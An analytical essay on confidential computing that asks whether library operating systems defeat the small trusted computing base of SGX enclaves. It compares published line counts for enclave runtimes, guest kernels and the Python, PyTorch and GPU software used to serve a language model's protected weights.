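# Do library operating systems defeat the small trusted computing base of enclaves?

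## What an enclave trusts and how software gets into one

An enclave is a region of a process's memory that the processor protects from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the machine's administrators. Intel added enclaves to its commodity processors in 2015 as Software Guard Extensions (SGX), and most enclave research uses that hardware. Enclaves are meant to let someone run a program on another party's computer, typically a cloud provider's, without trusting that party.

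The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security property to hold. For a program in an ordinary cloud, it is very large. *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven* (Baumann, Peinado and Hunt, 2014) includes the provider's hypervisor, firmware and management software, its administrators, cleaners and guards with physical access to the machines, and law enforcement bodies in any country where a copy of the data may be stored. *Panoply* (Shinde, Le Tien and colleagues, 2017) describes a web server of under 200,000 lines of source code that relies on some ten million lines of operating system. An enclave removes all of this from the TCB, leaving only the processor and the code the user loads into the enclave, which may range from a few hundred lines to a few million.

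Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to serve it from a rented machine. The model's weights are the learned numbers of its neural network, and anyone who has them can copy the model, so the company encrypts them before sending them. A server program decrypts the weights inside an enclave, keeps them there and answers customers' queries. The host is the machine around the enclave, including its operating system, hypervisor and administrators.

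Designers of enclave systems assume the host is malicious. In the threat model of Baumann and colleagues, the host controls all software outside the enclave and all hardware outside the processor package, so it can probe memory, rewrite network traffic and interrupt the server indefinitely. It can also refuse to run the server, which no enclave prevents. Their model, like most later designs, excludes side channels, which are leaks through timing, cache use and the like. This leaves a real gap however little code the enclave holds, because SGX reports to the host which memory page the enclave was accessing when a page fault occurred.

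### How the weights reach the enclave

Access controls protect enclave data while it is in the processor's cache. When the data moves to main memory, the processor encrypts it and adds an integrity check. An administrator who dumps the memory gets ciphertext, and altering it triggers a fault.

None of this helps the company unless it can check remotely that the enclave holds the company's program. For this it needs attestation, a signed hardware report identifying the code the host loaded. The processor computes a hash of the enclave's initial contents, called the measurement, and a quoting enclave puts this hash in a signed statement called the quote. The chain of trust ends with the processor's manufacturer.

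Haven, the system that Baumann and colleagues designed at Microsoft Research, has a deployment procedure that fits the example almost without change:

1. The company puts the server program, its libraries and the weights into an encrypted disk image and keeps the key. It sends the provider the image and a small unencrypted loader.
2. The provider creates an enclave and loads the loader, which the processor measures.
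3. The loader generates a pair of cryptographic keys and sends the company a quote that contains the public one.
4. The company compares the measurement with the value it expects. If they match, it encrypts the disk key with the loader's public key and sends it over.
5. The loader recovers the disk key, opens the image and starts the server.

(The Haven prototype ran on an SGX emulator and skipped the attestation, sending the disk key in the clear.)

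The quote shows that a particular piece of code started on a genuine processor, but not whether that code is well written. If the server has a bug that lets a crafted query read out its memory, attestation still succeeds, and an attacker can extract the weights.

### Why ordinary programs do not run in an enclave

A program normally makes a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, accept a network connection, start a thread or obtain memory. SGX forbids enclave code to make system calls directly. *Graphene-SGX* (Tsai, Porter and Vij, 2017) explains that this is so that code in the enclave can check what the kernel returns before the program uses it.

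So the program has to copy the arguments to memory outside the enclave, leave through an ocall (a call from the enclave to the host; the reverse is an ecall), let the host make the system call, and come back in with the result. This is slow. *SCONE* (Arnautov, Trach and colleagues, 2016) measured how many file writes per second a test program could make through Intel's development kit, and found an overhead of about an order of magnitude.

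Existing software is not written to use this detour, which is a bigger problem than the detour's speed. Tsai and colleagues report that even a modestly complex program such as the R statistics environment needs dozens of system calls, and that components unrelated to a program's main purpose often rely on obscure details of Linux's behavior. More than 99% of the programs in the Ubuntu distribution also load libraries while they run, but the SGX measurement covers only the enclave's initial contents. An off-the-shelf inference server, which reads large files, opens sockets and runs many threads, would stop at its first system call.

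The detour also gives the host a way to attack. Programs assume that the kernel returns correct results, but a hostile kernel can return false ones. Security researchers call this an Iago attack. When the server asks for fresh memory, the host may return the address of a region already in use, so that the server overwrites its own data. The host may also report reading more bytes than the server requested, or let two threads hold a lock that only one should have. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the enclave's own code does the damage. The enclave needs extra code to check every result, and the work of checking grows with the variety of calls. Baumann and colleagues counted more than 300 system calls in Linux and well over 1000 in Windows, and doubted that anyone could make such checking work for arbitrary programs.

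### Three ways in

Engineers have developed three designs for running software in an enclave. They differ in how much code they put inside and in how wide they leave the host interface, the set of calls and shared data through which the enclave and the host communicate. Putting more code inside enlarges the TCB but tends to narrow the interface, because that code can do work that would otherwise require a call to the host.

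A library operating system (library OS) packages the functions of an operating system as a library and loads it into the enclave along with the application. When the application requests an operating system service, the library OS does most of the work inside the enclave and calls the host only for basics such as raw storage and threads. This allows "lift-and-shift", which means moving a whole application into a protected environment unmodified. Haven did this for Windows programs, including Microsoft's SQL Server, with only 22 different calls to the host and a "shield" layer that checks the results. Graphene-SGX did it for Linux programs with 28. Tsai and colleagues examined each of the 28 and judged that the enclave could easily check the host's results for 18. They classed two as unsafe because the system did not yet protect information about files, such as directory listings.

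A thin wrapper leaves the operating system's work to the host and only passes the calls along, with checks. SCONE puts the application and a standard C library inside the enclave, forwards system calls to the host, and encrypts file and network data before it leaves. In Panoply, by Shinde and colleagues, even the C library stays outside, and the enclave holds a small layer that hands calls to the host and aborts if an answer looks wrong. They called the principle "delegate-rather-than-emulate". The drawback is a wide interface. Panoply supports 254 functions of the POSIX standard, and for many of them, including signals and timers, it does not guarantee that the host behaves as the standard requires. Some authors call SCONE and Panoply library OSes too.

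Partitioning splits the application so that only the code that handles secrets runs inside the enclave. In the example, the code that decrypts the weights and computes with them would go inside, while the code that accepts connections and writes logs could stay outside and make system calls as usual. The host interface then consists of ecalls and ocalls specific to that program. Developers choose where to split the program by hand or with a tool such as Glamdring (Lind, Priebe and colleagues, 2017), which works out the split from their annotations.

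Newer hardware offers a fourth container, the confidential VM, which is a whole virtual machine, including its guest kernel, that the processor shields from the host. System calls work normally because the kernel that handles them is inside the VM, but this also makes the kernel part of the TCB.

### From 250 lines to a whole operating system

Researchers sought a very small TCB before SGX existed. *Flicker* (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008) used an instruction on AMD processors that could start a fresh, protected piece of code at any moment. It suspended the operating system, ran a block of at most 64 kilobytes with interrupts and outside access to its memory switched off, erased the secrets and resumed the operating system. A separate security chip measured the block, so a remote party could check what had run. An application had to trust as few as 250 additional lines of code. This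 count excludes the application's own sensitive code, such as the few functions that check a password, which the programmer had to write or extract. Switches were also slow, taking tens to hundreds of milliseconds even for small modules.

Haven took the opposite approach six years later. Its library OS contained a large subset of Windows and had millions of lines of code, and its designers wrote that "our goal is not to minimise the TCB". They wanted to give cloud customers roughly the same security as keeping their own hardware in a locked cage at someone else's data centre. They argued that the user controls all the code in the enclave and can scan, inspect and update it.

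Critics soon objected to the size of library OSes. Arnautov and colleagues built a simple Linux library OS, ran three common services on it without SGX, and reported that it increased the TCB about fivefold on average and halved throughput. Shinde and colleagues reported that the TCB of library OSes was two orders of magnitude larger than that of their own wrapper. Tsai and colleagues replied that these concerns were greatly exaggerated and that much of the difference came from incidental choices, such as which C library a system includes.

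The argument behind these numbers is least privilege, the rule that each part of a program should have only the access it needs. Lind and colleagues apply it to enclaves. All code in an enclave can reach all the data in it, so an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw anywhere in that code to get at the secrets. The number of flaws rises with the amount of code, so code that doesn't need the secrets should stay outside. Melara, Freedman and Bowman (2019), in *EnclaveDom*, add that much of the code comes from third-party libraries that application developers rarely have the time or expertise to inspect. A library OS also usually shares one memory space with the application, which removes a protection that ordinary systems have. A faulty image decoder can then corrupt the library OS's table of open files. *EnclaveDom* keeps the code inside the enclave but divides it into compartments that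 cannot read one another's memory.

The least-privilege argument is sound, but it proves less than its proponents sometimes suggest. A flaw matters only if an attacker can reach it, and a large library may go mostly unused. Moving code out of the enclave can also add calls across the boundary, each of which needs its own checks, and Lind and colleagues acknowledge that a complex interface also affects security. A thin wrapper also does little about flaws in the application, which goes into the enclave whole, and Arnautov and colleagues expressly exclude application bugs from their threat model. If the inference server is enormous, a thinner layer beneath it still leaves a large amount of trusted code in the enclave.

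### Four promises of a small TCB

People who praise a small TCB have at least four different benefits in mind, and they do not stand or fall together.

An enclave shuts out the host's owner. Haven, for example, was meant to protect against malicious employees of the provider and government subpoenas. Code size alone does not weaken this protection. The processor encrypts the memory of a million-line enclave just as it does that of a 250-line one, so an administrator who dumps the memory of either learns no model weights. To get them, he would need a side channel, a hardware fault or a flaw in the code inside the enclave.

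A small TCB is also supposed to let a person review the code or a tool verify it. McCune and colleagues hoped that a precisely limited TCB would bring formal proofs of security within reach. Shinde and colleagues thought such proofs were within reach for their roughly 20 kLoC, but not for library OSes in the near future. Whether code can be reviewed or verified depends on its absolute size. A fivefold increase is decisive if it makes the code too large for a team to read, but nearly irrelevant if the code was already far too large.

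A small TCB may also mean that few exploitable flaws remain, which is the concern of the least-privilege argument. How many remain is an empirical question, and line counts are only a proxy for the answer. The language of the code, its age and the number of places where hostile input enters plausibly matter too. For the inference server, hostile input comes from the host as false answers and from customers as crafted queries.

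The last benefit is that a verifier can learn something useful from the attested hash. McCune and colleagues made "Meaningful Attestation" an explicit goal, so that a verifier would learn more than that untold millions of lines had run. The hash's usefulness depends on what it covers as well as on how much code there is. Tsai and colleagues point out that Haven's measurement covers Haven itself and is the same for any application, while theirs includes a signed list of hashes for the particular program and its libraries. The hash's usefulness also depends on who the verifier is. The company built the disk image and can recognise its hash, but a customer who wants assurance that the server does not record his queries receives the hash of a large body of software that he has not read and that changes with every library update.

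A library OS could thus make an enclave's code infeasible to review while still locking the owner out, so the claim that it "defeats" the small TCB may hold for one promise but not another. Line counts show directly how much code there is to review, but estimating flaws from them requires an assumption about bug density. Vulnerability records and audits test that assumption. Experiments in splitting software show how much of the code needed to be inside the enclave, and deployed systems show whether outsiders can use the hash.

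## Line counts of library OSes, thin wrappers and guest kernels

In 2016 and 2017, three groups that had each built their own system published the fivefold and hundredfold figures for library OSes and the reply that such concerns are exaggerated. Much of their disagreement comes from what each group included in its total.

Arnautov and colleagues, who built the thin wrapper SCONE, measured whole services. They compared the code size of a service on a library OS with that of the same service on an ordinary Linux C library, the standard functions that nearly every program uses to open files, allocate memory and start threads. The fivefold average is the ratio of those two totals. For SCONE itself, they reported a "0.6×–2× increase in code size" over four common servers.

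Shinde and colleagues compared only the supporting layers, without the application. Their wrapper, Panoply, had about 20 thousand lines of source code (kLoC), and a library OS together with its C library had roughly a hundred times as many. Adding their own example application, a web server of just under 200 kLoC, to both sides lowers the ratio to about ten. The two claims are therefore closer than they look, because a ratio of supporting layers is always larger than a ratio of complete enclaves.

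### The C library

Tsai and colleagues, who built Graphene-SGX, replied with a breakdown. They counted their own code and took the figures for SCONE and Panoply from the papers on those systems. All values are in kLoC:

| Component | Graphene-SGX | SCONE | Panoply |
|---|---|---|---|
| C library | 1,292 (glibc) | 88 (musl) | outside the enclave |
| Library OS | 34 | none | none |
| Shield and platform layer | 22 | 99 | 10 |
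| Total | 1,348 | 187 | 10 |

In total lines of code, Graphene-SGX is about seven times the size of SCONE (the paper's text gives nine) and 135 times the size of Panoply. Nearly all of Graphene-SGX's code is glibc, the C library of most Linux distributions. SCONE uses musl, a much smaller library that lacks some of glibc's features. Without the C libraries, Graphene-SGX has 56 kLoC, SCONE has 99 and Panoply has 10, so the library OS is a little over half the size of one thin wrapper and less than six times the size of the other.

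The introduction to the same paper gives slightly different numbers without the C library: 53 kLoC for Graphene-SGX, 97 for SCONE and 20 for Panoply. Shinde and colleagues reported the same total of 20 for Panoply and described more than half of it as boilerplate that a tool could verify later, which may be why the table has only 10. If Panoply is counted as 20 kLoC, Graphene-SGX is less than three times as large.

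Whether it is fair to leave glibc out of the count depends on whether the software must run unmodified. Tsai and colleagues argue that the choice of C library has little to do with the choice between a library OS and a wrapper, and that Graphene could easily support musl for programs that don't need the rest of glibc. That works for a developer who is willing to recompile, as SCONE's users must. But most binaries that a Linux distribution ships expect glibc, so a company that assembles its inference server from stock packages gets glibc too. Glibc's 1,292 kLoC are best attributed to running unmodified software rather than to the library OS, but people who choose a library OS for its convenience will usually have to trust that code as well.

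Panoply trusts less code because it leaves the C library outside the enclave, but its line count is also small because it does less. Tsai and colleagues point out that Panoply checks the host's behaviour for only 91 of the roughly 250 standard functions it supports, and that POSIX defines 1,191. They conclude that a library OS and a wrapper don't differ much in size after adjusting for functionality. This is convincing when the library OS's 56 kLoC is compared with SCONE's 99. It is less convincing for Panoply, because the library OS is three to six times larger and nobody has measured how much of that difference its extra functionality explains.

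### Memcached counted three ways

A comparison of supporting layers can't show how large a complete enclave is. Lind and colleagues counted complete enclaves for one application, Memcached, a server that keeps pairs of keys and values in memory. They compared their own partitioned version, in which the Glamdring tool had left part of the program outside, with the whole program on SCONE and on Graphene:

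| Part of the TCB (lines) | Partitioned | SCONE | Graphene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memcached | 12,450 | 28,807 | 28,807 |
| Generated code and interface checks | 5,662 | none | none |
| C library or library OS | none | 105,885 (musl) | 693,221 |
| Intel's SGX development kit | 24,688 | none | 24,688 |
| Network encryption (Stunnel) | none | 14,606 | none |
| Total | 42,800 | 149,298 | 746,716 |
| Size of the binary | 770 kB | 3.3 MB | 4.1 MB |

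Intel's development kit makes up 58% of the smallest total, so even a carefully partitioned program consists mostly of general-purpose code that its developers did not write.

The partitioned version is 106,498 lines smaller than the SCONE version. About three quarters of the difference, 81,197 lines, comes from replacing musl with the development kit. Doing without Stunnel saves another 14,606 lines. Leaving some Memcached functions outside the enclave saves 16,357, but Glamdring adds 5,662 lines of its own.

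That replacement is possible only because of the split. The kit provides a limited set of C functions, and the code in the enclave calls out to the host for any others it needs. The partitioned Memcached has 146 ocalls, 82 to C library functions and 64 to application functions, and 41 ecalls in the other direction. So the partitioned version stays small by relying on a wide interface, much as Panoply does.

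The count understates the size of the SCONE version, because it includes musl and Stunnel but none of SCONE's own shield code, which Tsai and colleagues put at 99 kLoC. Adding that code brings the SCONE version to about 248 kLoC. The partitioned version is then roughly a sixth of that size, rather than the third that Lind and colleagues report.

Graphene's column is harder to interpret. Its 693,221 lines have no breakdown. The total is twelve times what Tsai and colleagues count for the library OS and shield together, so it almost certainly includes a C library, but it is only about half of what they count for glibc alone. The most likely explanation is that the two groups included different parts of glibc, whose source code contains variants for many kinds of processor. A build for one machine uses only some of these variants. The groups also differ by a fifth on musl (105,885 lines against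 88 kLoC). Lind and colleagues count the whole development kit as trusted by Graphene, while Tsai and colleagues write that Graphene trusts only one helper enclave from the kit, which approves the launch of other enclaves.

The Graphene version has five times as many lines as the SCONE version, but its binary is only a quarter larger. Graphene has about 180 counted lines per kilobyte of binary, compared with about 45 for SCONE and 56 for the partitioned program. Unless the 4.1 MB figure for Graphene's binary omits libraries that it loads later, most of the lines in Graphene's total never became part of the program.

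We can roughly redo the comparison by counting musl and the shield code for both systems. Memcached then has about 248 kLoC with SCONE and about 191 with Graphene, or 205 if it also needs Stunnel. These totals are only rough, because they mix counts from two groups and assume a version of Graphene with musl that its authors describe only as feasible. On these figures, the library OS adds no more code than the wrapper does, and the partitioned version is still four to six times smaller than either.

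### Fewer calls, more code

A line count does not measure the width of the host interface. In *SGX-LKL*, Priebe, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2019) counted 302 calls from the enclave to the host in Panoply's source code and 38 in Graphene-SGX's, and found 24 for Haven in its paper. They did not break down SCONE's interface because its source is not public, but they expected it to resemble Panoply's since SCONE forwards system calls.

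These numbers also depend on counting rules. The Graphene-SGX paper had reported 28 calls and the Haven paper 22. The Graphene-SGX code may also have changed between its two counts.

Priebe and colleagues sorted the parameters of every call by how hard they are to protect. The easiest kind is a buffer of bytes, which the enclave can encrypt and authenticate. Memory addresses and identifiers such as file names are harder. The hardest are values whose meaning depends on the call, such as the size of a file. If the host runs the file system, the enclave can check that a reported size is plausible but not that it is true. In calls for input and output, Panoply accepts 74 values of this hardest kind from the host, and Graphene-SGX accepts seven.

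SGX-LKL started from the interface and then added whatever code was needed to support it. It has seven calls:

- two that read and write blocks of a disk image
- two that receive and send network packets
- one that waits for network events
- one that passes on hardware exceptions
- one that reads the time

The first version of SGX requires an eighth, to change the permissions of memory pages. Everything else happens inside the enclave. A modified musl passes the application's system calls to the Linux Kernel Library, a port of the Linux kernel that runs as ordinary program code. This library provides Linux's file systems, network stack and disk encryption, and a virtual private network (VPN) that encrypts all traffic.

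For the company with the inference server, this changes what the host can see. Graphene-SGX leaves the file system to the host, so the host learns the name and size of the file that holds the weights and sees which parts of it the server reads. The host also handles some of the waiting and waking when threads share a lock, so it learns detailed information about the server's state and can partly control the order in which threads run. With SGX-LKL, the host sees requests for encrypted 4-kilobyte blocks and their positions in one large image, and the locks are handled inside the enclave. SGX-LKL can also hide the pattern of requests by issuing them at fixed intervals, adding dummy requests and shuffling the blocks. With emulated enclaves, this protection slowed the training of common neural networks on one machine by 14% to 21%.

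Panoply, Graphene-SGX and SGX-LKL put progressively more of the operating system inside the enclave, and their host interfaces shrink from 302 calls to 38 to seven. More code inside the enclave does not guarantee a smaller interface, however. Haven contains millions of lines of code and has its own file system and network stack, but it needs more than three times as many calls as SGX-LKL because it relies on the host to coordinate threads.

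Seven calls can also expose a lot of code to the host. A network packet from the host passes through part of the Linux network stack inside the enclave before the VPN software can reject it as forged. The host could exploit a flaw in that part of the stack even though the interface has only one call for receiving packets. With Graphene-SGX, the same packet goes through the host's network stack, which the enclave doesn't trust anyway.

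Four of the seven people who designed SGX-LKL had also worked on both SCONE and Glamdring. In the Glamdring paper, they cited the principle of least privilege in arguing against systems such as SCONE, and two years later they helped to put a Linux kernel in an enclave. These positions are consistent because Glamdring is meant to limit the damage from flaws in the enclave's own code, while SGX-LKL is meant to stop the host from observing the enclave or feeding it false data through the interface. But the change suggests that researchers who knew both approaches well did not regard the number of lines of code as decisive.

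### Guest kernels

Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024), in *Gramine-TDX*, measured several candidates for the guest kernel of a confidential VM on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the company's technology for such VMs. They counted only lines that the compiler actually used. With a static analyser, a tool that examines source code without running it, they also estimated the number of places where a running kernel reads a value that the host controls:

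| Kernel | Compiled kLoC | Binary (MB) | Places where host input enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.19 as shipped with Ubuntu 22.04 | 2,048 | 68 | 15,628 |
| Linux 5.19 patched and configured for TDX | 2,046 | 56 | 1,098 |
| Linux 6.1 configured for Firecracker | 1,067 | 27 | 911 |
| Gramine-TDX | 57 | 1.2 | 177 |

The kernel configuration for Firecracker, Amazon's system for small virtual machines, leaves out most optional features, but the resulting kernel still has more than a million lines. Gramine-TDX, a small kernel built from the library OS Gramine (formerly Graphene), has about 1/36 as many lines as the Linux kernel for TDX.

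The two versions of Linux 5.19 are almost the same size, but the TDX version has only a fourteenth as many places where host input enters. Unlike in the enclave systems above, narrowing the interface did not require more code.

Having few entry points doesn't guarantee security either. Kuvaiskii and colleagues cite an attack called Heckler, in which the host injects an old type of interrupt that Linux mistakes for a system call from a program inside the VM. That single entry point could give the attacker full control. Linux developers have since fixed the flaw, and Gramine-TDX ignores this interrupt.

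About 40 of Gramine-TDX's 57 kLoC come from the existing library OS, and the other 17 are new code that replaces the lower layers of a conventional kernel. The library OS had 34 kLoC in the 2017 table. If the two counts follow similar rules, it has grown by less than a fifth in seven years.

Gramine-TDX is smaller than Linux partly because it does less. It leaves the file system and the network stack to the host, runs only one process at a time and does not support graphics processors, which rules it out for most large language models. The 57 kLoC count also seems to leave out some code that ends up in the binary. Kuvaiskii and colleagues say that 70% of the 57 kLoC is reused, but that the share is about 90% when they count all the libraries and tools they reused, including a cryptography library and a parser for configuration files. The new code is 17 kLoC in both cases, so the larger total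 must be around 170 kLoC, though some of the tools never run inside the VM.

The figures for Linux also leave out code, because they cover only the kernel. The disk image of an ordinary VM also holds system tools, preinstalled programs and shared libraries. An application in either kind of VM brings its own C library.

Critics in the 2017 dispute compared library OSes with thinner layers, but guest kernels are now a relevant comparison too. A company that rents protected hardware today can also choose a confidential VM with an ordinary Linux kernel, which has two million lines of compiled code and is larger than a library OS such as Gramine.

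### What the counts can support

The gap between source code and compiled code is as large as most of the gaps in dispute. Kuvaiskii and colleagues note that recent Linux kernels have more than 20 million lines of source and over 15,000 configuration options. The compiled Ubuntu kernel includes about two million of those lines. Counting all the source code therefore makes the same kernel look ten times larger. By comparison, Graphene-SGX was only seven times the size of SCONE in the 2017 table. Smaller inconsistencies appear within single papers. Lind and colleagues, for instance, give Memcached 28,807 lines in one table and 31,100 in another.

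An attacker can also reach only some of the code. Gramine-TDX has 57 kLoC, but its designers say that only about 5 kLoC are potentially vulnerable to the host and need a security review. Of those, 3 kLoC handle general virtual machine tasks, such as discovering devices, and 2 kLoC are specific to TDX. The designers found a similar analysis of Linux infeasible because it would require tracing every entry point through the whole kernel. Even the number of entry points is an estimate, because the analyser that counts them flags some harmless places and misses some dangerous ones.

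The 5 kLoC figure applies to an attacker who controls the host. Kuvaiskii and colleagues exclude malicious or exploitable applications from their threat model, so it does not cover a customer who sends a crafted query to the inference server. That customer could exploit a flaw in the server's code to get the weights without attacking the kernel, so a smaller kernel or library OS helps very little here.

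These figures follow no common rule, and they all come from people with a system to promote. Arnautov and colleagues measured a library OS they had built for the comparison, and Tsai and colleagues could not check SCONE's size because its code is closed. Nine of the twelve people behind Glamdring had also worked on SCONE, and Glamdring's table leaves out SCONE's shield code. Four of the six behind Gramine-TDX worked for Intel, which sells the hardware Gramine-TDX runs on. This doesn't mean that anyone cheated. Tsai and colleagues printed the unflattering total of 1,348 kLoC, and Lind and colleagues showed how much of their own TCB was Intel's development kit.

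Because of these problems, only large differences in line counts are meaningful. The wrappers and the Graphene and Gramine library OSes each have about 10 to 100 kLoC of their own code, and their ranking by size depends on the counting rule. Glibc and a Linux guest kernel each have one to two million lines by the counts above, so they are much larger under any reasonable rule. How much a library OS matters depends on the size of the program it supports. A layer of 56 kLoC triples the size of Memcached but adds less than 6% to an application with a million lines.

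## Line counts of Python, PyTorch and the GPU software

Most inference servers have far more than a million lines of code because they consist almost entirely of general-purpose software. The server program, for example vLLM, schedules queries from many customers to keep the hardware busy. It uses PyTorch for the arithmetic, a framework that stores the weights as tensors (large arrays of numbers) and provides operations on them. PyTorch passes the most compute-intensive operations to specialised numerical libraries. The server program and PyTorch both need the Python interpreter.

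*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) lists the parts of one such server with their licences. vLLM 0.19.0, PyTorch, the attention library FlashAttention-3 and the GPU programming language Triton are open source. NVIDIA's CUDA Toolkit 12.8 and its matrix library cuBLASLt are proprietary.

A company can run this software in an SGX enclave with a library OS, but then the CPU must do the arithmetic. To use a GPU, the company needs a confidential VM, because NVIDIA's protection covers a whole VM and its GPUs. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting the step that turns text into numbers, adds that such a VM can hold terabytes of memory, while paging limits the practical size of an SGX enclave. The enclave server and the GPU server therefore need separate line counts.

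### From the disk to the GPU

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced how data moves between a confidential VM and its GPUs. They used Intel TDX and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. On a server like theirs, with the weights on an encrypted disk, the weights take this path:

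1. The host delivers encrypted blocks of the disk image. The guest kernel copies them out of memory that it shares with the host and decrypts them, so the weights first appear in the clear in the kernel's memory.
2. The server's loading code, written in Python, asks for the file. The C library passes the request to the kernel, and the data arrives in the server's own memory.
3. PyTorch turns the data into tensors. It may also convert the numbers to another format or cut a tensor into pieces for several GPUs.
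4. NVIDIA's driver software encrypts the tensors with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering, and puts the result in a buffer outside the protected memory. The general-purpose library OpenSSL does the encryption.
5. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, decrypts it and keeps the weights in its own protected memory.
6. To answer a query, the server sends commands over an encrypted channel to a small control processor on the GPU, which runs NVIDIA's firmware. GPU routines then read the weights and multiply them with the customer's data.

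In an SGX enclave, the library OS replaces the guest kernel, and there are no GPU steps. PyTorch and its numerical libraries read the weights from enclave memory each time they use them.

Only some of this code has to handle the weights' values: the disk decryption, the copying functions, PyTorch's tensor code, OpenSSL, the driver and the matrix library. The Python interpreter works with the names and shapes of tensors and never needs their values. vLLM's scheduler, the web server, the logging packages and the code that splits a customer's text into tokens don't need them either. FlashAttention combines intermediate results and doesn't use the weights, but its routines run in the same GPU memory as the weights.

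Code can steal the weights if it runs in the same process. A Python package that the server imports for logging can get a list of live objects from the interpreter, pick out the tensors and write them to a network connection. Deleting the copy in main memory after loading doesn't prevent this, because code in the same process can fetch the weights back from the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.7 gigabytes per second for protected transfers from one GPU, so fetching 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 13 seconds. Encrypting the link doesn't prevent this either, because the driver decrypts the data for whatever part of the process requested it.

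### A tally of the layers

The TCB for the weights therefore includes all the code in the server process and the library OS or guest kernel below it. Debian, a Linux distribution, publishes line counts for its source packages, which cover most of these layers. The counts include tests and code for other processor types.

The only available figure for vLLM is "100,000+ lines", from Morph's *nano-vLLM* (2026), a vendor's blog post that gives no source. All line counts in the table below are in kLoC, and "native" means C, C++ and assembly.

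| Layer and version | Native | Python | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library OS and shield (Graphene-SGX, 2017) | 56 | none | Tsai and colleagues |
| C library (glibc 2.42) | 1,305 | 14 | Debian |
| Python 3.13.12 | 660 | 710 | Debian |
| PyTorch 2.9.1 | 1,030 | 1,473 | Debian |
| oneDNN 3.9.1, for arithmetic on the processor | 888 | 3 | Debian |
| vLLM | over 100 in all languages | | Morph |
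| PyTorch's other numerical libraries | unknown | unknown | |
| OpenSSL and third-party Python packages | unknown | unknown | |
| *GPU server only:* | | | |
| Linux 5.19 configured for TDX, in place of the library OS | 2,046 (compiled lines) | none | Kuvaiskii and colleagues |
| NVIDIA's open kernel driver 550.163.01 | 1,166 | under 1 | Debian |
| CUDA libraries | closed, size unknown | | |
| GPU firmware 550.163.01 | closed, 37 MB compressed | | Debian |

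The layers of the enclave server with known line counts total about 6.2 million lines, if vLLM is taken as exactly 100,000. The library OS makes up 0.9% of that total, or 1.4% if we count only native code and exclude vLLM. Counting the layers of unknown size would lower this share further. These layers include Eigen, gloo and flatbuffers, which Debian's package of PyTorch 2.12.1 needs but which Debian packages separately.

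However, the counts for the known layers are also too high, because a running server contains neither PyTorch's tests nor most of glibc's variants for other processors. In January 2022, Sokrates' *pytorch / pytorch* (2022) counted 1,191 kLoC of main code and 477 kLoC of tests in PyTorch's repository, so tests made up 29% of the combined total. OpenNN's *Source lines of code* leaves out tests, third-party code and all Python, and counts 834 kLoC of C and C++ in PyTorch 2.12.0, plus 86 kLoC of GPU code. OpenNN is a rival library, so its count may be biased towards making PyTorch look big, but it is lower than Debian's. By OpenNN's count, PyTorch's C and C++ code alone is 15 times the size of the library OS.

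Nobody appears to have counted the compiled lines of such a server. The Ubuntu kernel that Kuvaiskii and colleagues measured uses about a tenth of Linux's source lines, but Linux is an extreme case because its source includes drivers for many devices. If the other layers of the enclave server also shrank to a tenth, they would have about 620 kLoC, and a library OS with Gramine-TDX's 57 compiled kLoC would make up 8% of the total. The library OS's share probably lies between 1% and 8%.

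The claim that the library OS matters little compared with the framework therefore holds for the old dispute between library OSes and thin wrappers. Replacing Graphene-SGX's 56 kLoC with SCONE's 99 kLoC shield changes the total by less than 1%. Counting glibc as part of the library OS would raise its share to 22%, but a wrapper that runs stock builds of Python and PyTorch needs glibc too.

The claim fails for a full guest kernel. The GPU server running Linux and NVIDIA's driver has about 9.4 million known lines of code, with 22% in the kernel and 12% in the driver. If a library OS as small as Gramine-TDX could replace Linux, the total would fall by a fifth, but the remaining 7.4 million lines would still be far too many for anyone to review. Gramine-TDX also does not support GPUs.

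The library OS may account for a larger share of the risk than of the lines. It has to process every response from the host, while much of PyTorch exists for training or for operations that a given model never uses. A flaw in the library OS may therefore be easier for a malicious host to reach than one in a rarely used part of PyTorch.

PyTorch is also growing much faster than Graphene's library OS, which grew by less than a fifth in seven years. Debian counted 671,000 lines of C++ code and 344,000 of Python in PyTorch 1.7.1, released in 2020. Version 2.9.1, released in 2025, has 942,000 lines of C++ and 1,473,000 of Python.

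### What the hash covers

Attestation doesn't require anyone to read these millions of lines, because a verifier only compares hashes. *SeSeMI* (2024) points out that the verifier can derive the expected hash independently. On a GPU server, the verifier also checks a report from the GPU. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases its session keys only after these checks succeed.

Most of a model server is loaded into memory after launch, however. Python opens its modules as the program imports them, and PyTorch loads its compiled libraries the same way. This complicates attestation but doesn't defeat it, because the measured code can check whatever it loads later, as it does in Haven and Graphene-SGX.

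*EnclaveX* (2026) describes a newer arrangement that uses SCONE to run an unmodified AI application inside a TDX confidential VM with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. A service called Trustee attests the VM, and SCONE then verifies the application through its own attestation. The verifier can therefore check the application separately, but the guest kernel remains in the TCB.

Code that the server generates while running is harder to cover with a hash. Triton compiles GPU routines on the machine where they will run. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, generates source code for a model and then compiles that code. On an ordinary processor, this can mean running a complete C++ compiler inside the enclave. The company computes the expected hash before the resulting machine code exists, so the hash can cover only the compiler and its input files. The compiler then belongs to the TCB, because a flaw in it can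 produce faulty code from correct input.

The hash may not determine which machine code runs. That code depends on the type of GPU and the size of the input, and sometimes on a speed test in which the software tries several routines and keeps the fastest. Asad and Grunseid warn that such tests are unreliable on protected GPUs, because NVIDIA restricts the timers to prevent side channels and they can return negative durations. Two servers with the same hash could therefore run different routines. A company can avoid some of this variation by compiling the routines in advance and putting them in the measured disk image, but it must then prepare a new image for every type of GPU and model.

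With a closed library such as cuBLASLt, a hash can prove that the server loaded the file NVIDIA published, but outsiders can't read the source code or rebuild the file from it. The same applies to the GPU firmware. NVIDIA's kernel driver is open, with well over a million lines of code, but it needs the closed firmware, according to the package description hosted by GWDG, a German academic computing centre. Observing the code as it runs is also difficult. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler switches off its GPU tracing in protected mode, a restriction meant to keep protected memory from leaking through the profiler.

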